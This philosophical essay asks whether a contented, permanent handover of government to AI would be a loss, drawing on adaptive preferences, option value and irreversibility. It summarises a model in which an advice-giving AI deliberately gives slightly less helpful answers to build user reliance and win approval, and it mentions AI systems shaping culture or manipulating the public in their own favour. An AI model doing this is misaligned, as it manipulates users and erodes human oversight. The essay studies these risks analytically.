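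Suppose an engineer lives through the handover, loses interest in politics and comes to love her garden. Making her give up the garden for a seat on a council would now harm her. But it may still have been better for her, at thirty, to become someone who enjoyed serving on a council. If so, her case is a stronger reason to prevent a handover than to reverse one. The same reasoning applies to children born afterwards, because they could still grow up to be either kind of person.

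The fault might instead lie in the options people had. A man who gives up wanting to be a jockey because he is too tall has adapted to his height, and nobody has wronged him. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, suggests that an important class of preferences is not autonomous because unjust conditions shaped them. To apply this to the contented society, we would first have to know whether it is unjust to deny people a say when machines govern well. If it isn't, their contentment is like the tall man's. If companies cheated people out of their influence, that was clearly unjust, at least to the people they cheated.

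Pettigrew thinks that even unjust pressure doesn't always spoil a preference. He imagines Holt, who has never wanted children but has one to escape the penalties that society and a partner impose for being childless. Looking after the child changes Holt's mind, as games that once seemed dull and repetitive turn out to be a way of forming a bond. If Holt then agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew considers the consent fully effective, because the new preference came from paying attention to parenthood itself. Threats leave people little room to decide what to want, while one-sided information leaves them that room but gives them few other ideas to consider.

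It therefore matters what later people have paid attention to. A citizen who has sat through trials before AI judges and read their decisions may have come to prefer them the way Holt came to value parenthood. Someone too absorbed in entertainment ever to think about the courts has formed no comparable preference. Many voters today also pay little attention to how their courts work.

### Every preference comes from somewhere

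Critics can answer that every preference, including present people's love of control, has causes outside the person. Requiring people to approve of how their preferences arose doesn't avoid this problem, because the standards they use to judge that also have outside causes, and so do the standards behind those.

Kulveit and colleagues concede much of this in a footnote to their discussion of culture, where they say that what people want, believe and value is largely a product of their culture. Their example is the modern Western view that individuality and freedom are a central source of human flourishing, which would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many cultures through most of history. They reply that we can still analyse how different cultural patterns affect people's welfare.

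That reply works when a culture makes people ill or miserable, because someone can recognise those harms without valuing freedom. It is weaker in the case of relative disempowerment, which someone would see as a loss only if they counted self-government as part of welfare. That view of welfare may itself be a product of the culture the footnote describes.

The regress does not make all preferences equal, however. Every belief has causes too, but a belief about the temperature is more trustworthy if it came from a thermometer than from a coin toss. We can stop the regress by finding a relevant difference between kinds of cause, without having to find a preference that had no cause. If the regress did discredit every preference, critics could no longer cite later people's contentment in favour of the handover.

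### Four conditions for both generations

The way a preference was formed plausibly counts against it if the person didn't know about the alternatives. Pettigrew describes a patient who agrees to dangerous surgery because films, novels, schools and parents have all taught her that only productive lives have value. Nobody has threatened her, but she has never encountered another view of what gives a life value.

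If the condition requires experience of both human and AI government, neither generation meets it. If it requires only a fair hearing for the other side, people today do reasonably well, because anyone interested can read arguments for AI government. Later people could do as well or better. One test would be whether their schools teach the best case for human government and whether anyone still defends it in public.

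People should also be able to change their preferences and act on the change. Present voters can do both, since a legislature that came to trust AI systems could give those systems more power. People in the contented society can change their minds but can't take back control. Like the fox, they don't want something they couldn't have anyway, though they may not reason as he does. Someone would have to bring the fox a ladder to find out whether he really dislikes grapes. Similarly, if later people turned down a workable offer to return power to humans, their contentment would not depend on being unable to have it.

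People today may have sour grapes too. No previous generation could have had a government that was both highly competent and incorruptible, so it was comforting to think that such a government would be stifling and that the quarrels of democracy were good for people. Someone who formed that opinion when no such government was possible should ask whether she would still hold it if one were possible.

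Some of those who live through a handover may also reconcile themselves to it on purpose. Elster opens his chapter with a prayer used by Alcoholics Anonymous, which asks for the serenity to accept what one cannot change. On his view, people who achieve this serenity deliberately can remain autonomous. But a preference can be fully a person's own and still fail to justify the limits it helps them live with. An innocent prisoner's sentence remains unjust even if he has trained himself to be serene about it.

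It also seems to matter who shaped the preference. If someone who benefits from a preference also produced it, people would probably have it whether or not it was good for them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI systems which create and spread culture may favour ideas that are easy for AI to understand and pass on, or that benefit AI systems generally. If they did, later people's contentment would be weaker evidence that losing control had been good for them.

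But elected governments run many of the schools that teach children to value elections, and those governments benefit when citizens accept the results. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that states extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. A strict version of this condition would discredit even a child's love for its parents. A milder version would require only that people also heard from others with different interests. In most democracies, they hear from opposition parties, churches, trade unions and foreign broadcasters. People in the contented society might hear only from the systems that govern them if those systems also supply the tutors, news and entertainment.

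A preference might also have to survive people learning where it came from, as the liking for ice cream did. A woman today who values her vote might recognize that she would probably have revered an emperor if she had grown up under one. Many people can accept this and still want a vote, because their reasons for wanting it don't depend on how they were schooled. A man in the contented society might learn that the entertainment he grew up with had spread because it made audiences easy to please. He could still defend his society on the grounds that its courts are fair.

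If a preference survives when its holder learns how it was formed, that alone proves little. The generous host in Pettigrew's example approves of her generosity on reflection, and thorough conditioning might withstand disclosure better than a sound opinion would. A preference that does not survive may still have been a good one. If a woman learns that she took up the violin only because her father wanted to impress the neighbours, she might give it up in disgust and lose something she was right to love.

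If we apply the same conditions to present and later people, present people clearly do better on only one, which is being able to act when they change their minds. How the two groups compare on the other conditions depends on facts about later people that the description of the contented society doesn't specify. If that society had open archives, independent teachers and rival AI systems, its people could form their preferences under better conditions than many people do today.

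### Evidence from conversations with Claude

Some of these influences are already visible in how people use AI. Sharma and colleagues drew their 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a single week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then graded the rest, from none to severe, for the risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For value judgements, occasionally asking Claude's opinion counted as mild, while systematically handing over moral judgement, with remarks like "I only trust your ethical guidance", counted as severe. In a validation test, more than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's.

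The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. If people had a hundred million such conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but fewer than 1% of those about software development.

Users mostly invited this influence. Where value judgements were at risk, nearly all users asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and few objected to the answer. This makes the condition about who does the shaping harder to apply, because the user often starts it.

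Users rated these conversations more highly, so a company that trained an AI system directly on user ratings could still reward it for giving verdicts. To look for such an incentive, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies and generated 32 replies to each. They then selected replies with a scoring model of the kind companies use in training. Selection barely changed how common disempowering replies were, so the scoring model did little to encourage or prevent them.

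Signs that a risk had come true were rarer. Users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%, which their regret often indicated. The researchers found no users who had made distorted value judgements, the kind of change closest to the one in the contented society, but their method would have missed any that users did not remark on. The risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated, but the researchers cannot tell whether this was due to Claude, its users or a change in which users left ratings.

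Sharma and colleagues assess disempowerment by whether people see the world accurately and judge and act by their own values, meaning lasting principles rather than passing wants. They do not count deference or lost skills as disempowerment in themselves, so someone who has satellite navigation but can no longer navigate by the stars is no less empowered. This standard can identify an AI system that leads someone away from her principles in an afternoon, but it does not specify which principles to use if the principles themselves change over two generations.

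### Measuring loss by the goals people start with

An August 2026 paper makes that choice explicitly. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI system that can only give advice, which people are always free to ignore. Write ε for the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round she does as the AI system recommends with probability ε, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance then changes to

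(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. Oberman's example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later she follows every turn and could not reconstruct the route alone, although her goals have never changed.

The AI system's reward is the user's approval, and people who already rely on it approve more readily. In each round it can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. In Oberman's numerical example, building reliance lowers approval by 0.1 points in that round and closes 1% of the remaining gap to full reliance, which would add one point in every round. Each round counts 5% less than the one before, and reliance does not fade within a session. If the user's reliance resets to zero after each session, building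 it increases the system's total discounted reward only when sessions last at least 16 rounds. Without any reset, these figures imply that the system would build reliance for 64 rounds, until about 47% of the person's behaviour followed its advice.

Oberman measures the person's loss by comparing what she could have achieved alone at the start with what she can expect now, judging both by her initial goals. If the AI system helps her achieve those goals, this reduces the loss and can turn it into a gain. Oberman leaves changes in the goals themselves to future work.

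Judging by initial goals suits the driver, who still wants to get to the same place, but it would decide the dispute over the contented society in advance. Suppose a citizen first values a share in governing at 10 and extra leisure at 4, and decades under AI rule reverse those values. She has given up her share in governing and gained the leisure. She is 6 points worse off by her initial goals and 6 points better off by her final goals. Holt's first child would also count as a loss by initial goals, because Holt did not originally want one.

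The result also depends on whose goals we treat as the initial ones. A man born a century after the handover may never have wanted to govern, so by his own initial goals he has lost nothing. We could find a loss only by using his ancestors' goals, which critics object to.

Fixing the goals at the start still has a practical justification. If a company judged its AI system by how satisfied people were in the end, the system could score well by changing what they wanted instead of helping them get it. Using their initial goals removes that incentive, but it also treats some real learning as a loss. A company might accept this drawback when it tests a product over a few months. Over two centuries the drawback would be much greater, because people would have much more to learn.

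### A well-formed preference for giving up control

If the objection is only to how a preference was formed, it gives no reason to discount the preferences of people who came to favour AI government under good conditions. Suppose a country spends forty years comparing human and AI government. Half its provinces keep human governments and half try AI ones, which voters can dismiss at any election. People move freely between provinces, and most adults have lived under both systems. Schools teach the best case for each. Many independent organisations provide news and tutoring, and firms that would profit from handing control to AI are not allowed to campaign for it. Before the final vote, every citizen receives an honest account of what has influenced public opinion, and 80% then vote to give AI systems permanent control.

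These voters meet all four conditions better than anyone alive today. Unlike the fox, they could have kept what they gave up, and like Holt, they have paid close attention to what they now prefer. If people have a robust desire to defer, which Sharma and colleagues accept is possible, improving the conditions might never remove it.

Someone who still calls the result a catastrophe could add another condition, such as requiring that people properly appreciate freedom before their preference counts. But if nobody who votes for AI government could meet that condition, she is objecting to what the voters want while claiming to object to how they came to want it. Critics already make the same complaint about people who call preferences adaptive.

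She could say instead that the voters are mistaken, since good conditions make errors less likely but don't rule them out. She would then need an argument for the value of self-government that does not depend on how anyone's preferences arose. The voters have tried both systems, and they could reasonably ask what she knows that they don't. Or she could accept that they have endorsed the change. That would fit Duvenaud's test of a good future, which is whether people would agree on reflection with how AI systems run things.

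Even then, she could object on behalf of people who did not vote. The voters' grandchildren will have no provinces run by humans to move to and no election at which to dismiss the machines. If they are content, they will have become so under conditions quite unlike those of the vote, so the care their grandparents took in forming preferences won't show that the grandchildren's preferences were formed well.

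## Do irreversibility and option value answer the objections?

Those grandchildren would be better placed if the voters had handed over power for ten years at a time instead of for ever. They could then keep or dismiss the machines as they preferred. This suggests a defence of human control that does not depend on showing that AI government is bad. If people may learn something important later, they have a reason to avoid choices they could never undo.

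### The value of being able to wait

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open because one may learn something before making it. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, imagined a government deciding whether to keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, before anyone knew how much either use would be worth. Logging would in effect be irreversible, but a government that waited could still log later.

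Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument in its simplest form, with two periods. In the first, the government preserves the forest (0) or develops it (1), and receives a benefit B₁ that depends on its choice. By the start of the second it has learned θ, the facts that settle how much each use is worth from then on. If it preserved the forest at first, it can now pick the better use, so it can expect

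B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}],

where E means the average over everything it might learn. If it developed the forest, it is stuck with development and can expect

B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)].

A careless planner would calculate the average benefit of each use in advance and pick the use with the higher average. This replaces the second term of the first formula with max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}. The original term takes the higher benefit for each value of θ and then averages, so it is never lower than the replacement. The difference between them is the option value.

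Suppose that logging in the second period is worth 50, and that the standing forest will turn out to be worth either 90 or 10, with equal probability. Each use is worth 50 on average, so the careless planner will log at once if that brings any immediate profit. A government that waits will keep the forest if it is worth 90 and log it for 50 if it is worth 10, which gives an average of 70. The option is therefore worth 20, and logging at once makes sense only if it brings in more than 20 extra in the first period.

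Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a plan for a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind risk. But waiting has option value only if people learn something in the meantime. The OECD lists three conditions for option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to gather new information.

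People can also be unsure what they will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, analysed choices between sets of options from which a person will later pick one. A diner who does not know whether she will want fish or steak may prefer a restaurant that serves both to one that serves only one of them. If she is equally likely to want either, and a dish is worth 10 to her when she wants it and 4 when she doesn't, a menu with one dish is worth 7 on average and a menu with both is worth 10. She gains from the longer menu even if she already knows everything about both dishes. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets*, a 1992 report, finds that when the worth of natural assets depends on uncertain future preferences, this uncertainty can be a powerful motive for conserving them.

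### Why the argument seems to escape the objections

Both kinds of uncertainty apply to a handover, since nobody knows how well AI systems would govern for centuries or how much later people will care about governing themselves. People today therefore have a reason to keep control for now, because later people could still choose to give it up, but couldn't get it back if it had already been handed over.

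This reason does not look paternalistic, since it leaves later people to choose for themselves. It also seems to rely little on present values, because later people's views would decide who governs them, just as the diner's later tastes decide which dish she eats.

The charge of status quo bias also seems to fail. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes precaution as paying a premium to "freeze the status quo", but the freeze is meant to gain time for learning, and there would be no reason for it if people could easily reverse the change. The same reasoning can even favour leaving AI in power. Suppose AI systems had governed well for two centuries and would return power on request, but restoring human government meant dismantling systems nobody could rebuild. People unsure about human government would then have a reason to leave the AI systems in power for a while.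 Because the argument depends on which change is irreversible, it also provides the kind of reason that Bostrom and Ord's reversal test requires.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, applies option value to the whole future. He thinks we may be confused about what is valuable, so we should preserve, and if possible improve, our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. He imagines a reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that only seemed best at the time. The 80% who voted for permanent AI government after forty years of trials would run the same risk.

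But Bostrom's version is less neutral than the diner's menu. He hopes for a humanity with sounder judgement, better coordination and more technology, whose values have not been corrupted. The contented society may have plenty of technology and coordination, but someone still has to decide whether its indifference to self-government is a corruption of earlier values or an improvement on them, which is what the two sides disagree about.

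He also uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include AI systems. Suppose the machines that govern the contented society keep studying what is valuable and would change course in light of what they learned. That society still has its options open, but humans no longer choose among them. A defender of human control has to explain why humans should be the ones to choose. She can say that people today have no way to check whether such machines would change course, and that machines trained to preserve one set of values might not. These are good reasons for caution now, but they would become weaker if AI systems proved open to correction over a long period.

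### A worked example

Suppose that permanently ceding control to AI is worth 100 if later people would approve of it when fully informed, and −300 if they would not, compared with 0 for keeping human control. The chance that they would approve is 80%. Ceding control now is then worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20.

Waiting a generation costs 15, because people go without the benefits of AI government in the meantime. If they then learn the truth, they cede control in the good case and keep it in the bad one. Waiting is therefore worth

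0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 − 15 = 65.

This is 45 more than ceding control at once, even though the handover was always likely to be good.

The result changes if people judge less well. Suppose they never reject a good handover, but detect a bad one only with probability r. The value of waiting becomes

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 × (1 − r) − 15 = 5 + 60r.

This exceeds 20 only if r is greater than 0.25. If r is zero, people cede control after a generation whatever the truth is, so they lose 15 points by waiting and gain nothing. If false alarms also led them to reject 10% of good handovers, they would lose another 8 points, and r would have to exceed about 0.38.

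The number r measures their judgement only in the bad case, and they can judge poorly there despite a good overall record. Most of the possible handovers in this example are good, so people who detected only a quarter of the bad ones would still be right 85% of the time, yet would gain nothing by waiting.

People's later judgement may be least reliable in the bad scenarios. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz discuss the argument that humanity should survive so that wiser descendants can decide whether to colonise space. They reply that most of the harm in the future would probably come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than we would. Similarly, the AI systems that would govern badly may be the most willing to manipulate the public before it decides. Waiting is worthwhile only if people spend the time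 in conditions that keep their judgement reliable, with independent sources of information and real knowledge of the alternatives.

They might also learn little by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. But people may find out how well AI systems govern only by letting them govern. In that case, they could cede control on trial. Suppose a bad trial costs 30 before people end it. If they always recognise a bad trial and can always end it, ceding control on trial is worth

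0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 74,

which is more than waiting.

| Course of action | Assumption | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Keep human control for ever | None | 0 |
| Wait a generation, then decide | People detect no bad handovers | 5 |
| Cede control permanently now | None | 20 |
| Wait a generation, then decide | People detect a quarter of bad handovers | 20 |
| Wait a generation, then decide | People detect every bad handover | 65 |
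| Cede control on trial now | People detect every bad handover and can always take control back | 74 |

A trial risks becoming permanent, for example because officials forget how to govern without the machines. If the chance of this is more than one in six, the trial is worth less than waiting, which has an expected value of 65. Option value therefore favours delegation that people can revoke, and it gives them a reason to wait when they are not confident that they could revoke it.

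The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the −300. If a bad handover were worth only −50, ceding control now would be worth 70, and waiting would be worth at most 65. Present people would have to choose the value of a bad handover before they knew what later people would think, so the calculation still depends partly on present values. But those values matter less than they would if present people ranked the two governments themselves, because a good handover is defined as one that informed later people would approve of.

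### An option that nobody will use

The diner gains nothing from having steak on the menu if she will always want fish. A standing offer to return power to the people of the contented society might be equally worthless if they would decline to govern no matter how much they learned.

We can compare two versions of that society. In one, a majority could dismiss the machines through a working procedure but never does. In the other, no such procedure exists. Their histories are otherwise the same. By the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, people are permanently disempowered only in the second version, where they have no realistic means of restoring their influence. Pettit's account of freedom also distinguishes the two. But the procedure has option value only if there was some chance that people would want to use it.

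Before a handover, nobody can know that this chance is zero. It is sensible to give something up to keep an option that will probably go unused, just as people insure houses that never burn down. Option value therefore gives present people a reason to be careful, but it does not give anyone a complaint if things go well. A man who drives home drunk and arrives safely has been reckless, but he has not caused an accident. Likewise, a generation that ceded control without waiting may have gambled irresponsibly with its descendants' future, but no catastrophe followed if the handover was one of the good 80%.

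Having the option might even be a burden. Kreps assumed that adding options never makes a set worse. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) also covers people who sometimes prefer fewer options so that they can commit themselves. A man on a diet, for example, may prefer a restaurant with no desserts. Citizens have the same kind of preference if they vote to abolish the procedure for dismissing their machines because they fear a demagogue might use it.

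One reply is that people who have stopped wanting to govern have already lost something. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* counts people as in control only if they can choose feasible goals that would not come about anyway, and can reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can get what they want without being in control. They want the sun to rise, and it does, but they do not control it. The people of the contented society are in a similar position if machines supply whatever they want without their having to do anything.

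The paper also describes how people can lose control while they still have the means to exercise it, for example by giving up or by replacing productive goals with unproductive ones. By that standard, the society with a working procedure could have lost control too, because it no longer sets goals for civilisation. But its people might answer that they considered those goals and decided to leave them to someone more capable. Whether they have lost an ability or only an interest depends on which goals count as productive, so the disagreement about values remains.

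### Who pays for waiting, and for how long

In the worked example, waiting is better than ceding control at once only if the loss from delay is less than 60r. That loss falls mostly on people alive now, some of whom will die waiting if AI government would have cured a disease or prevented a war ten years sooner. Much of the benefit of a better decision will go to later people. A policy meant to respect later people's autonomy therefore restricts present people, who may object that they would happily accept the risk. They have a strong case if the risk is theirs alone, but a permanent handover also commits people who have not agreed to it.

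Human control has dangers of its own. A nuclear war that killed everyone during the wait would end every option, including trying AI government. If extinction were worth −350 on the example's scale, a little worse than a bad handover, a 3.5% chance of it over the generation would account for the whole loss of 15. Someone who thinks AI government would make such a war much less likely could reasonably want the handover sooner.

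Waiting is also harder to justify if it fails to preserve the option. A single country that refuses to delegate may fall behind its rivals, and the competition that Duvenaud describes may then force it to delegate anyway. It would have given up the benefits of earlier delegation without keeping the choice. To preserve the choice, the main states and companies would have to agree to wait together, and such agreements are hard to reach.

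Option value does not justify waiting forever. Suppose that people would detect half of all bad handovers if they decided after one generation, and 70% if they decided after two. If each generation of waiting reduces the value by 15, deciding after one generation is worth 35 and deciding after two is worth 32. The extra learning is worth less than the value lost by waiting, so they should decide after one generation, even though they would still miss half of the bad handovers.

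Keeping human control permanently is even worse. It is worth 0 in the example, while ceding control immediately, without learning anything, is worth 20. The option value argument for human control therefore does not support a constitutional ban on AI government that nobody may ever lift.

Bostrom gives a further reason to count permanent human control as a possible lock-in. He thinks that permanently ruling out any transformative change in human nature might be an existential catastrophe, because our successors could be much better off than we are. He also says that humanity could stagnate for ever under a stable global regime that blocks new technology. A world state that kept humans in charge by preventing them from changing, or from building anything more capable than themselves, might close off more options than a handover that people could revoke.

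### Which options matter

Waiting a generation is also irreversible. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that every decision is irreversible in some sense, since time runs in one direction. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. A government that delays drilling for oil by five years loses the use of the oil during those years.

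Sunstein also argues that every side of a decision may involve serious irreversible losses. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But the money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered either, and a country that turns to nuclear power instead may cause other lasting harm. Sunstein thinks the irreversible losses from climate change do justify the irreversible costs of preventing it. He reaches that conclusion by comparing how likely and how large the losses are, since their irreversibility cannot settle the question.

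The same is true of a handover. If people cede control permanently, they lose the option of governing themselves. If they wait, people whom better government would have saved will die, and the particular people who would have been born after an early handover will never exist. We cannot choose between these courses by counting the options each one closes. AI government could also open many new options, such as cures for diseases and more ways to live.

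Defining control as the ability to set and reset goals offers a less arbitrary way to rank options. A government that logs a forest loses one option, but people who can no longer change their collective goals also lose their say over which other options to use, including whether to plant new forests. This is a good reason to protect the ability to reset goals more carefully than most other things, whatever one thinks the goals should be. People take more care over a constitution than over an ordinary law for a similar reason.

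But control comes in degrees, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* stresses that one must always specify who has it and at what level. After humanity has lost control of its overall direction, someone in the contented society can still set and change the goals of her own life, and perhaps those of her town. Most people today have little control at that highest level, though they belong to groups that have some. If the machines gave her much more control over her own life than anyone has now, she might reasonably think the trade a good one. Anyone who wanted to show that she was wrong would have to explain why control at the highest level matters so much more than control at the others.

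### Does irreversibility make a loss catastrophic?

By stipulation, the people in the contented society have no realistic way back, but in practice this would be hard to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates how much influence people have at a given time from the probability that they will lose it permanently. People might have almost no influence and still be likely to recover it, as citizens under a short military occupation often are. Failing to recover it by a particular date doesn't prove that the loss is permanent either. One needs to explain why people would remain unable to recover it, for example because no one could repair the power grid without the machines' help.

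Suppose we know that the loss of control is permanent. Sunstein says that on one understanding, irreversibility makes a serious harm worse but cannot turn a trivial one into a reason for alarm. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, for example, but it doesn't call for special precautions. Similarly, a claimant who asks a court to halt a project before trial has to show that the harm would be serious as well as irreparable.

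Under Greaves's definition of existential catastrophe, permanence can turn a bad period into a catastrophe. Imagine a future that would last a million years and be worth 100 a year under human control. If AI rule reduced this to 10 a year for two centuries and people then recovered fully, the future would lose less than 0.02% of its value. If the same AI rule were permanent, the future would lose 90%, which is above the illustrative limit of 80%. But if life under AI were worth 90 a year, a permanent handover would remove only 10% of the future's value, however long the future lasted, because each additional year would add to the value that remains as well as to the loss.

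A permanent handover also destroys option value, even if it later turns out well. In the worked example, people who cede control at once reduce the expected value of the future from 65 to 20. If extinction is worth −350, they have lost 45 of the 415 points at stake, or about 11%. That is a very large loss for one decision, but it is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. If they then discover that the handover was bad, the expected value falls to −300 and they have lost 88% of what was at stake, which is a catastrophe.

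On these figures, the decision to cede control would itself count as a catastrophe only if the handover was more than 95% likely to be bad. Someone who thought so would do best to keep human control, which is worth 0, so ceding control would have to carry an expected loss of more than 280 points to be a catastrophe. Anyone that confident of a bad outcome already has a strong objection to AI government without appealing to option value.

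Bostrom says that if we are unsure whether an event would be bad but sure that it would not be good, we have reason to prefer that it not happen. He concludes that an outcome we reasonably judge might be existentially bad can count as an existential risk even if nothing is actually wrong with it. This may justify calling the contented society a risk. But his first step requires confidence that the event would not be good. Critics think a handover might be very good, so we would also have to weigh what humanity might lose by refusing it.

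On some views, irreversibility is part of what makes a handover a loss, and doesn't only make the loss worse. On Pettit's account, people are unfree if they can't reverse the handover, even if nothing else about their lives changes. The account of control as the power to reset goals has a similar implication. Both views explain how a permanent handover could be a loss for people who never suffer from it, but neither shows how much of the future's value would be lost with their freedom or control.

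Sunstein's other conception of irreversibility concerns the loss of things that are different in kind from whatever might replace them. People who mourn an extinct species of tiger do not think any sum of money would be a like-for-like replacement. Someone could say that a species that governs itself is also unique, and that no amount of comfort is the same kind of good. This may be true, and it explains why a calculation in points can seem to miss what is at stake. But Sunstein does not take such goods to be infinitely valuable, and says that seeing a loss this way does not by itself settle what to do about it. People give up unique things for other goods, as when they leave the village where they grew up. Anyone who calls the permanent loss of self-government a catastrophe still has to argue that it outweighs what people would gain.
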